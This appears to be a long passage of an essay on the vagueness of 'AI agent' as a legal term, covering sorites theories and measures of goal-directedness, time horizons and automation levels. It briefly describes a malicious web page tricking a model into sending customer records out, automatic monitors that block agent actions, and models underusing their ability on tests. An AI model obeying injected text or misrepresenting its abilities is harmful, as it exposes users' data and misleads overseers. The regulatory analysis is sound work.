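In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning rather than knowledge. Suppose we introduce the word "nice" for numbers and specify only that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. We cannot find out whether 14 is nice, because we have not given the word enough meaning to settle the question, but we could add a clause about 14.

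Under Fine's theory, supervaluationism, a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the word completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose the admissible ways of making "agent" precise put the first agent anywhere from configuration 8 to configuration 17. Then it is true that configuration 5 is not an agent and that configuration 20 is. "Configuration 12 is an agent" is neither true nor false, because it is true if agency begins at 9 but false if it begins at 15.

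"There is a last configuration that is not an agent" is nevertheless true. Every way of making the word precise produces such a configuration, though not always the same one. The small-step premise is therefore false, but we cannot name a step at which it fails. Graff, whose own theory comes up below, complains that when somebody tells us that there is a last non-agent, we naturally ask which one it is and expect the question to have an answer. Fine has to say that it doesn't. (More recently, Fine (2017), in *The possibility of vagueness*, presented a new approach to the logic of vagueness.)

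In return, the theory preserves logical connections between unclear statements. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are both unsettled, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no admissible way of making the words precise makes both true. Similarly, it may be unsettled whether configurations 12 and 13 are agents, but it is false that 12 is an agent and 13 isn't, because 13 can do everything 12 can.

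It seems that nobody will discover the cutoff, so whoever writes the rule has to choose it. Fine thinks that filling such a gap in a word's meaning extends the meaning without changing it. Sorensen thinks that lawmakers who stipulate a precise meaning are changing the subject. In *Against Metaphysics by Fiat*, Zeller similarly rejects the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that an arbitrary stipulation can settle whether a vague word applies to a borderline case.

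A legislature can provide that configuration 12 has certain duties "for the purposes of this Act" without settling whether 12 is really an agent. Still, Fine's account suggests two limits on this choice. If drafters want to keep using the word "agent", they should draw the line within the unsettled range, since a rule that began at configuration 2 would wrongly call autocomplete an agent. And in this series they should not count 12 as an agent and 13 as a non-agent.

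Diana Raffman reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks there are many equally permissible places to stop applying a vague word. Suppose we go through the ages of ballerinas from 60 down to 20. One competent speaker may stop calling them old at 33 and another at 32, and neither has made a mistake. Unlike a stopping place in ordinary speech, a cutoff in a statute has authority over other speakers.

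### Degrees of truth

Another way out is to say that truth comes in degrees. Smith (2008) argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that an accurate theory of vagueness must allow for statements that are neither fully true nor fully false, but somewhere in between. As Cobreros et al. explain, Smith replaces tolerance with a weaker principle of closeness. If two configurations are almost the same, then "this is an agent" must be almost, but not necessarily exactly, as true of one as of the other. On this view, the small-step premise is appealing because it is very nearly true.

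We can show how this works with a rule from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* sets out. Truth runs from 0 to 1. If P is true to degree x and Q to degree y, then "if P, then Q" is true to degree

min{1, 1 − x + y}.

A conditional "if P, then Q" is perfectly true if Q is at least as true as P. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the drop in truth from P to Q. Suppose "configuration k is not an agent" is perfectly true for configuration 1 and its degree of truth falls by 0.05 at each step.

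| Configuration | "It is not an agent" | "It is an agent" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the 20 conditionals is then true to degree 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. For example, "if 10 is not an agent, neither is 11" gets 1 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.95.

To chain the conditionals, we need a rule for combining two premises. Łukasiewicz's strong conjunction gives "P and Q" the degree max{x + y − 1, 0}, where x and y are the degrees of P and Q. One standard approach counts a step of reasoning as sound if its conclusion is at least as true as the strong conjunction of its premises. We start with a premise of degree 1 and a conditional of degree 0.95, so the next statement must have a degree of at least 1 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.95. After another step, the minimum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. After n steps it is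 1 − 0.05n, which is 0.50 after ten steps and 0 after twenty. Each step lowers the minimum by only 0.05, but twenty sound steps can lead from a completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

The result depends on the rule for combining premises. Another standard rule multiplies their degrees of truth. Under that rule, if each conditional were 0.95 true, the conclusion would have to be at least 0.95 to the power 20, or about 0.36, true. A third rule takes the lower of the two degrees. It would leave the conclusion at least 0.95 true, so the paradox would remain. Defenders of degrees also need to explain why configuration 6 gets 0.75 and not 0.8.

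Williamson objects that fuzzy logic gives the wrong result for exact duplicates. Suppose we install configuration 11 on two identical computers. "The left one is an agent" and "the right one is not an agent" are both half true. The usual fuzzy rule for "and" takes the lower of the two values, so "the left one is an agent and the right one isn't" is also half true. But the two computers are exactly alike, so we should reject that sentence completely.

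A fuzzy logician could reply by using the strong conjunction, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But it also gives 0 to "the left one is an agent and the left one is an agent", which only repeats a half-true statement and should therefore get 0.5. Fine raised this kind of problem in 1975. If the value of "P and Q" depends only on the values of P and Q, no single rule can give 0 for one pair of half-true statements and 0.5 for another. A fuzzy logician can keep both kinds of "and", but then has to say which of them an English speaker means.

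A rule-writer can still borrow the basic idea and grade the duty. Configuration 11 might have half the reporting requirements of configuration 21, and no company would face a large new burden because of one small permission. But the degree to which it is true that something is an agent measures how well the word "agent" fits it, and the duty should presumably depend on harm. Permission to send data to other computers might greatly increase the damage the model could do, while moving it only 0.05 along the scale in the table. A graded duty would therefore need its own scale. Some duties are also hard to divide, since a company cannot get half a licence to release a product.

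### A line that depends on the purpose

In *Shifting Sands*, Delia Graff (2000), who later published as Delia Graff Fara, describes a man who has some ground coffee. If he wants to make a drink, it seems that one grain fewer can never make the difference between enough coffee and too little. But if he wants to use the coffee to tip a very fine balance with a stack of quarters on the other side, one grain can make the difference, and nobody finds this puzzling. Whether "enough coffee for his purposes" leads to a paradox therefore depends on what his purposes are.

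On Graff's theory, to call people tall is to say that they have significantly more height than some norm, and what is significant depends on our interests. One of those interests is to avoid wasting effort, so it usually isn't worth distinguishing two things that we can see are almost the same. Graff calls such things "the same for present purposes". The boundary therefore cannot lie between two neighbours in a series while we are comparing them. It may lie between another pair, but it will have moved if we compare that pair instead. So each instance of the small-step premise is true while we are considering it, even though the generalisation is false.

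This explains why we were inclined to believe the premise in the first place, which Graff thinks Fine and Williamson leave unexplained. Fine suggested that we believe the premise because the step at which it fails seems arbitrary. Graff answers that if somebody keeps tugging your ear, it will be fairly arbitrary which tug finally makes you angry, but nobody infers that you will put up with it for ever.

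According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jason Stanley doubted Graff's claim that vague words express properties that depend on our interests, and other critics say that related theories explain how speakers behave but don't address the original puzzle, which is about heights and ages. The coffee example still shows that a precise enough purpose can make one small step matter, whatever the correct theory of "tall" is.

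Suppose a company's staff inspect the day's code every evening, and a rule aims to ensure that no change reaches customers before a human has seen it. The relevant question is then whether the model can publish its changes before the inspection, which a single permission could decide. Its ability to correct comments or read web pages is irrelevant. The aim "prevent serious harm" is less precise, like "make some coffee". It rules out starting at configuration 1, and probably also at 21, but allows many starting points in between. Drafters could narrow the range by comparing the consequences of setting the line too early and too late, as discussed in a later section.

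Graff also gives an example of a line that works without a precise purpose. A teacher divides a class by height into an A-league and a B-league basketball team. Even if the heights form a smooth curve, the teacher can truthfully say afterwards that the tall pupils are in the A-league, and could have said so if the division had been slightly different. An art collector who has to cut a painted spectrum into a red half and an orange half may do well to cut quickly, because if the collector agonises over it, the colours on either side of every possible cut will look too similar to separate.

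Committees that draft definitions are in the same position as the agonising collector. If they compare configuration 12 with 13, and then 13 with 14, every line will look wrong. Choosing a line and moving on may help, but not for long, because a company just above the cutoff can pay lawyers to compare its product with one just below. The teacher rarely has to answer that sort of challenge, but a legislature should expect it and will need an answer.

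### The edges of a grey zone

The sorites argument also applies to a rule with a grey zone. A regulator could exempt configurations that are clearly not agents, cover those that clearly are, and decide the unclear ones case by case, but the rule would still need a boundary where the unclear cases begin. Configuration 1 is clearly not an agent, and one more small permission never seems to turn something that is clearly not an agent into an unclear case. So we can run the argument again with "clearly not an agent" in place of "not an agent".

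Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine expresses it with an operator D, for "definitely". A statement A is indefinite when neither DA nor D(not A) holds, which Fine abbreviates as IA. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man, then I(Herbert is bald). James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, so he may be a borderline case of a borderline case, in which case II(James is bald). We can keep adding operators, and it would be odd if the vagueness stopped at some level.

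The problem therefore arises twice for several of the theories. Sorting statements into true, false and indefinite replaces one suspicious boundary with two. The range from 8 to 17, used above to illustrate supervaluationism, was exact, but "admissible way of making 'agent' precise" is surely vague too. The table of degrees rated configuration 2 slightly below 1 as a non-agent, which is hard to believe when the program only suggests several lines at once. If we keep its value at 1, some later configuration must be the first to drop below 1, and we can ask why it is that one. Epistemicists can respond more easily, by saying that we don't always know what we know.

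R. M. Sainsbury concludes that vague concepts classify things without setting boundaries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sees falling under such a concept as more like being drawn to a magnetic pole than like fitting into a pigeonhole.

A grey zone for "unclear cases" would thus leave some companies unsure whether they were in it and had to consult the regulator. The regress stops if the regulator lists the permissions that put a product in the zone, because "may run tests without asking" is much less vague than "is an unclear case of an agent". But the regulator has then stipulated two lines instead of one. The advantage is that a company just inside the zone might only have to ask for a ruling, so being slightly on the wrong side of a line has milder consequences.

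### How much the argument proves

The sorites argument supports the claim that the ordinary meaning of "agent" sets no exact cutoff, or at least none that anyone could find. The replies above largely agree on this, though epistemicists accept only the weaker claim that no one could find the cutoff. In 1902, Charles Sanders Peirce described vagueness in a way that suits legislation. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a proposition vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible case as included, because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". A legislator shown the 21 configurations before a vote on AI agents could probably have said at once whether the first and the last counted as agents, but there may have been no answer for configuration 11.

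The two ends of the series can still differ, because small differences add up. The argument is paradoxical only because we are so confident that configuration 1 is not an agent and configuration 21 is. Someone who concludes that unattended software is just a fancier autocomplete, and that a rule cannot treat the two differently, saves the small-step premise, which we had independent reason to doubt, by rejecting one of the claims we had most reason to believe.

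It also does not follow that a stipulated line is illegitimate. Smith contrasts the vague term "heavy" with the precise "weighs over 20 kilograms". Similarly, "may change more than ten lines of code without asking" is false of configuration 13 and true of configuration 14. The small-step premise clearly fails between those two configurations, so this phrase produces no paradox.

Critics can still call the line arbitrary, but they could mean two things. They might mean that a cutoff of nine or eleven lines would have been just as good. That is usually true and rarely much of an objection, because if the rule needs a line, it has to go somewhere. Or they might mean that there is no reason to put a line anywhere near ten, which would be a serious objection if it were correct. The sorites argument supports only the milder complaint. To support the serious one, a critic would have to show that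 products on either side of the whole region pose the same risks. (Whether a law can manage without an exact line, leaving courts to apply the vague word, is a separate dispute among legal theorists.)

### Adding autonomy in small steps

Small steps also cause a practical problem, even if everyone agrees on what "agent" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two everyday cases from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. In one, you have an unwelcome task, and it never matters whether you do it today or tomorrow. In the other, you are on a diet, and you don't care about the difference one chocolate will make to your weight. Each choice seems reasonable, but the task never gets done and the diet fails.

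Suppose a rule requires a safety review before any release that substantially increases a product's autonomy compared with the previous release. To remove any vagueness, the regulator counts each new permission in the series as one point and defines "substantially" as five points. A developer launches configuration 1 and adds one permission a month. Every release scores one point, so none needs a review. After 20 months, the developer is selling configuration 21, which no one has reviewed.

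Each month, the developer may remove the approval request that customers complain about most, without trying to evade the rule. Lowering the trigger to one point would require a review every month, and a developer could still stay below it by splitting permissions into smaller ones.

A better remedy is to compare each release with a fixed baseline instead of with its predecessor. If the baseline is the last reviewed version, and configuration 1 was reviewed at launch, the five-point trigger requires new reviews at configurations 6, 11, 16 and 21. A cumulative test does much the same by adding up the increases since the last review, or over a set period such as a year. With a one-year period, the same developer would reach five points within five months. The period must be long enough to catch slower growth, however, because a developer who added one permission every three months would score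 only four points in any year and would not trigger a review.

Resetting the baseline after each review brings back some of the original problem on a larger scale. Reviewers might approve moves from 1 to 6, from 6 to 11, and eventually to 21, although they would never have approved a move from 1 to 21. They should therefore also assess each version as a whole, and compare it with the first version as well as the last one they approved. Raffman's and Graff's work on vagueness suggests this would help, because people who consider two neighbours together tend to put them in the same category, even if they would have separated them when considering each alone. A reviewer who sees only what changed since last month will find it especially hard to notice how much the product has changed overall.

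Adding up points also assumes that permissions contribute separately to the risk, which they may not. Fine mentions the straw that breaks the camel's back, where nobody is tempted to think that one more straw can never matter. Permission to read web pages might be fairly harmless in a model that cannot send anything out, as might permission to send data in a model that reads only the company's own files. With both permissions, the model could read a malicious page that tricks it into sending customers' records to a stranger. The regulator could respond by requiring a review for certain combinations, whatever their total score. It would also have to prevent developers from resetting the baseline by launching configuration 15 under a new name.

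## Measuring goal-directedness and autonomy

Counting permissions is a crude way to measure agency. Under the regulator's points system, permission to correct comments scores as many points as permission to send data to other computers. Researchers have looked for better measures, such as how strongly a system pursues goals or how much it can do without help. With a good enough measure, a legislature might be able to write a numerical threshold into its rule instead of using the word "agent".

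### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's suggestion that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful into a calculation. Newton's laws directly predict a falling stone's parabolic path, whereas describing the stone as wanting to reach the ground leaves the path to be explained. The network that picks moves for AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well, while a mechanical description is an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "start heating if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

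The calculation compares two families of explanations for a record of what a system did. A device explanation is a rule that goes straight from inputs to actions. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the device explanations, and let M_g be the same average for the agent explanations. If the observer begins by treating the two families as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

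P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons and occasionally made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanations fit its moves overwhelmingly better. They also fit better when it followed the walls, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid them. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did.

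The probability that a system is an agent measures how confident we should be that it is one, which is different from how much of an agent it is. Similarly, a doctor can be almost certain that a patient has a mild fever. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. It was less efficient than the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon, yet the odds that it was an agent were higher, at about 98,000 to 1. The triangle was unlikely to have reached the blue balloon by accident, because the balloon was hard to get to, and the longer trip also provided more evidence. If a rule covered any system that was, say, at least 95 per cent likely to be an agent, a company's duties could depend on how long inspectors had watched its product.

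The result also depends on which explanations the observer includes. In one run the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The agent explanations were much more probable than the device explanations if they allowed a change of goal, but less probable if they did not. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the resulting probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Their method also gave a 92 per cent probability that 100 random moves came from a device, even though neither family of explanations fitted them well. The possible goals are easy to list for a triangle among balloons, but harder to settle for a coding model. An inspector would have to decide whether to include "please the user", "pass the tests" and "finish quickly", and the company's lawyers might prefer a different list.

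### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also builds on Dennett, but it measures degrees of goal-directedness. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much knowing a system's goal improves our predictions of what it will do. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. MEG is how much better we can predict the mouse's move if we know it wants the cheese.

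First we write down the goal as a utility function, which here gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Then we predict what a mouse with that goal would do at every possible level of competence, adding as few other assumptions as we can. For a single choice, the prediction gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility and β is a number for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with infinite β always gets the cheese. Finally, we pick the β that best fits the real mouse and compare its predictions with random guesses:

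MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, p_β is the predicted probability of the action the mouse takes, and the average is over the mouse's actual behaviour. If the system makes several decisions, we add the terms for each decision.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. Its average log-probability is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. A random guess between two actions gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.37 nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The same formula gives these scores for other mice:

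| How often the mouse goes for the cheese | Score in nats | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 3% |
| 75% | 0.13 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 28% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.64 | 92% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 100% |

A mouse that goes for the cheese 75 per cent of the time is halfway between random and perfect if we measure goal-directedness in pieces of cheese, but less than a fifth of the way if we measure it in nats. A rule that applied to "at least half the maximum goal-directedness" would therefore start at 75 per cent on the first measure and at about 89 per cent on the second.

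The measure has some sensible properties. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system that cannot affect the cheese always scores 0. More strangely, a mouse that avoids the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident, though one could make such scores negative.

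Systems that make more decisions can also score higher. A mouse that makes ten separate choices and gets each right 90 per cent of the time scores about 3.7 nats, while one that makes a single choice and always gets it right scores 0.69. A cutoff of 1 nat would cover the first mouse and exempt the second. The score also depends on how difficult the task is. In an experiment on a windy grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the score of an optimal system fell because the goal was easier to reach by luck, which made reaching it weaker evidence of trying.

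For a regulator, the most serious problem is choosing what to measure goal-directedness towards. If we allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always invent a goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. But a system's score may be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure what it is really pursuing, so a low score is weak evidence that a product has no goals, especially if its maker chose what to test.

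Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. In the series of 21 coding configurations, adding one small permission might make the score jump or even fall. A jump could be mistaken for the beginning of agency when it only reflects the test. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a 4 by 10 grid and warn that the measure may be intractable to compute for much larger problems.

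### Do models use the skills they have?

A mouse that finds the cheese 90 per cent of the time might be a keen mouse with a poor sense of smell or a lazy mouse with an excellent one. MEG gives them the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

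GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best result the model could get with its actual abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Acting at random gives an average of 15 centimetres. The model averages 17 but could reach 18 if it used its abilities fully, so its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A less capable model that can reach only 16 centimetres scores 1 if it averages 16.

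The difficult part is finding R*. The model could measure blocks with a noisy instrument as many times as it liked before building. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first had the model separately estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while the environment replaced 20 per cent of their actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

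They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, even on tasks with at most five blocks. The models often stopped measuring too soon. Most could estimate a block's height reasonably well as a separate task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Encouraging the models to try harder helped only somewhat, and models that scored well on one task tended to score well on others, which suggests that the measure picks up something fairly stable. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, so the method is of more lasting interest than the rankings.

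The method depends on models using their full ability on the separate, simpler tasks. If a model also measures carelessly there, it will seem less capable than it is, the estimate of R* will be too low, and the model will look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues note that a score above 1 would reveal such an underestimate, but a model that underuses its ability equally on every task might score exactly 1.

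*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also addresses the problem that a model may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. The researchers first checked an agent's capabilities, then changed its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The researchers also trained probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether they could find the goal there before and after the agent reasoned about its next step. Probes could eventually help distinguish systems that behave alike in tests but for different reasons.

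Even a perfect version of Everitt and colleagues' score would be an odd basis for a safety duty. The score measures how much of its ability a model uses toward a goal, so a weak model that uses all of its ability scores above a powerful one that occasionally uses less, although the powerful one could do far more damage. A company could also lower its product's score by making it use less of its ability. Everitt and colleagues connect high scores with danger, since an AI system would have to be very goal-directed to use unethical means for a distant end. They add that many ethical principles require goal-directedness to be partial; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A test with wooden blocks cannot distinguish a model that would commit fraud from one that only measures carefully.

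### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do by themselves comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

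METR gets this figure in four steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has people do them to find out how long they take. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the collection at about 230 tasks from about 80 families.
2. Each model attempts each task around eight times, inside a program that lets it take actions.
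3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent.

We can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. A curve through both points has s ≈ 0.58. It implies that the model would still fail about one in eight tasks that take a person ten minutes, and would complete more than a quarter of those that take 24 hours.

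Any single horizon is a poor summary because it depends on the reliability required. Opus 4.5 set a record on the 50 per cent measure but was about level with older models on the 80 per cent measure. If a rule covered models with a horizon of at least two hours, Opus 4.5 would be well above or well below the cutoff, depending on which reliability the drafters had in mind.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy." Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so the tasks gave little evidence of where its abilities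 ended.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that point, the existing tasks can show that a model is above some level but not how far above. A rule with a 10-hour cutoff could still use them for a model like this, but a 100-hour cutoff would require tasks that take an expert more than two weeks of full-time work, and someone would have to pay experts to do them.

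The statistical choices also matter, though less than the shortage of hard tasks. METR found that capping task length at 8 hours would reduce the 50 per cent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. It also thought the 80 per cent horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent higher, but found it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50 per cent increase. These differences matter little on a chart of six years' progress, but if a company's model were 10 per cent above a legal cutoff, the choice of statistical method would decide whether the duty applied.

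A horizon of 16 hours refers to the time a human would need for the task. A model might finish the same task in minutes, so the figure doesn't mean that the model worked for 16 hours without help. The test also measures capability more than autonomy, because METR lets every model run by itself to see what it can achieve, regardless of what customers will later allow it to do.

Success on the tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, while people at work often deal with colleagues, changing goals and disagreements about whether a job was done well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons in real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is growing. If so, a cutoff based on METR's tests might start to apply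 well before models can do equally long jobs in an office. That could be a reason to change the cutoff, or it could be welcome as a safety margin.

### Anthropic's levels of automation

Another approach is to look at how people split their work with AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

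| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasionally helps with lookups or ideas | Work much as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
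| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic adopted the scale, calling the levels AL0 to AL5, for a prototype index of how much of its own research Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company worked from internal records such as Slack messages. It found that Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. (How much faster the research goes as a result is a separate question, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses.)

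These levels come much closer than a time horizon to measuring autonomy in the ordinary sense, because they describe what people still do. A few borderline ratings also couldn't explain such a large change in six months. But Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and several cases fall between levels. Approval mode sounds like AL4 because the coding model works from one general request, but like AL3 because a human decides on every edit. The top level is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's wording allows "little or no human involvement", while Mint describes Anthropic's AL5 as having no human in the loop. A system that asks one question a month could be at level 5 on the first description but not the second.

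The percentage of work at AL4 also depends on how we divide the work into tasks. Suppose a laboratory lists ten tasks, counts them equally and finds two at AL4, which makes 20 per cent. If it then splits one of those two into five smaller tasks, all at AL4, it has six out of fourteen, or 43 per cent, though nothing in the laboratory has changed. Epoch AI splits a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but a company that had to stay below 30 per cent would have an incentive to divide its tasks in a way that lowered the percentage.

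### One model with many scores

Claude does some of Anthropic's research at AL4 and some at lower levels, so Claude has no single level. The coding model would likewise be at about AL2 in suggestion mode, around AL3 or AL4 in approval mode, and at AL4 or AL5 in unattended mode, depending on whether anyone checks the result in the morning. Its time horizon, which METR would measure with approvals turned off, would be the same in all three modes.

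A model's time horizon also depends on the surrounding program that gives it tools and feeds back the results. Epoch AI notes that METR slightly modified this program for two of OpenAI's models. A company with a better program might get a longer horizon from the same weights. An evaluator who reports a score therefore needs to say which model was tested, which tools and permissions it had, and who was monitoring it.

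It can be hard to say who was watching an agent. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor examined every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to humans.

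These agents always act under oversight if an automatic monitor counts as oversight. If only human attention counts, the monitoring brings people in on about 50 cases a week, though the staff who assigned the work may also check the results. Autonomy in the ordinary sense is about human involvement, which favours counting only human attention. A regulator mainly worried about deleted databases might reasonably count the monitor too, because a monitor that blocks a deletion protects the database as well as a person would. This disagreement can't be resolved from the figures, but without them the two sides might not notice it. Some researchers avoid part of the problem by grading the role left to the user, an approach that belongs with graduated duties.

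### What kind of scale?

Even when everyone agrees on a score, it may support fewer conclusions than it seems to. An ordinal scale, such as the levels AL0 to AL5 or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels of autonomy, gives only an order. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps, so going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same increase as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. A ratio scale, such as weight or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

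We can renumber the levels of an ordinal scale in any way that preserves their order. Suppose one company does half its research at AL2 and half at AL4, and another does all of it at AL3. Both average 3. If we renumber levels 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 4 and 8, the first company averages 5 and the second 4. Neither numbering is more correct, so a rule should not rely on the average. It can rely on the share of work at AL4 or above, which renumbering doesn't change.

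Averages of this kind are common in the field. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for making the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for overlooking a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. Overlooking a better tool twice therefore lowers the total as much as misusing a tool once, even if the misuse deleted a customer's files, which is probably more harmful.

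Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring time horizons in hours, which are on a ratio scale, doesn't put capability on a ratio scale. On Lewis's account, we have to make two inferences, one from the score to whatever the test measures and another from that to capability itself. Each inference usually preserves order but need not preserve ratios. If you get 6 out of 10 on a maths test and I get 4, you are probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to conclude that you are 50 per cent better. For sprinting, the second inference is nearly perfect, because being fast is more or less the same thing as having a short time. Most abilities are more like football, where speed is useful but the best players in history do not run ten times as fast as their opponents.

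The same horizon measurements can make a gain in capability look large or small, depending on how capability is assumed to relate to hours. Going from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about 7 hours, more than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If capability were proportional to hours, as Lewis points out, a few months' progress would have exceeded everything that came before. If each doubling of the horizon is instead an equal gain in capability, the step was about a seventh as large as the earlier progress, since it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 9.2 between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5.

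Lewis makes a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in roughly the way an IQ score combines many puzzles. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

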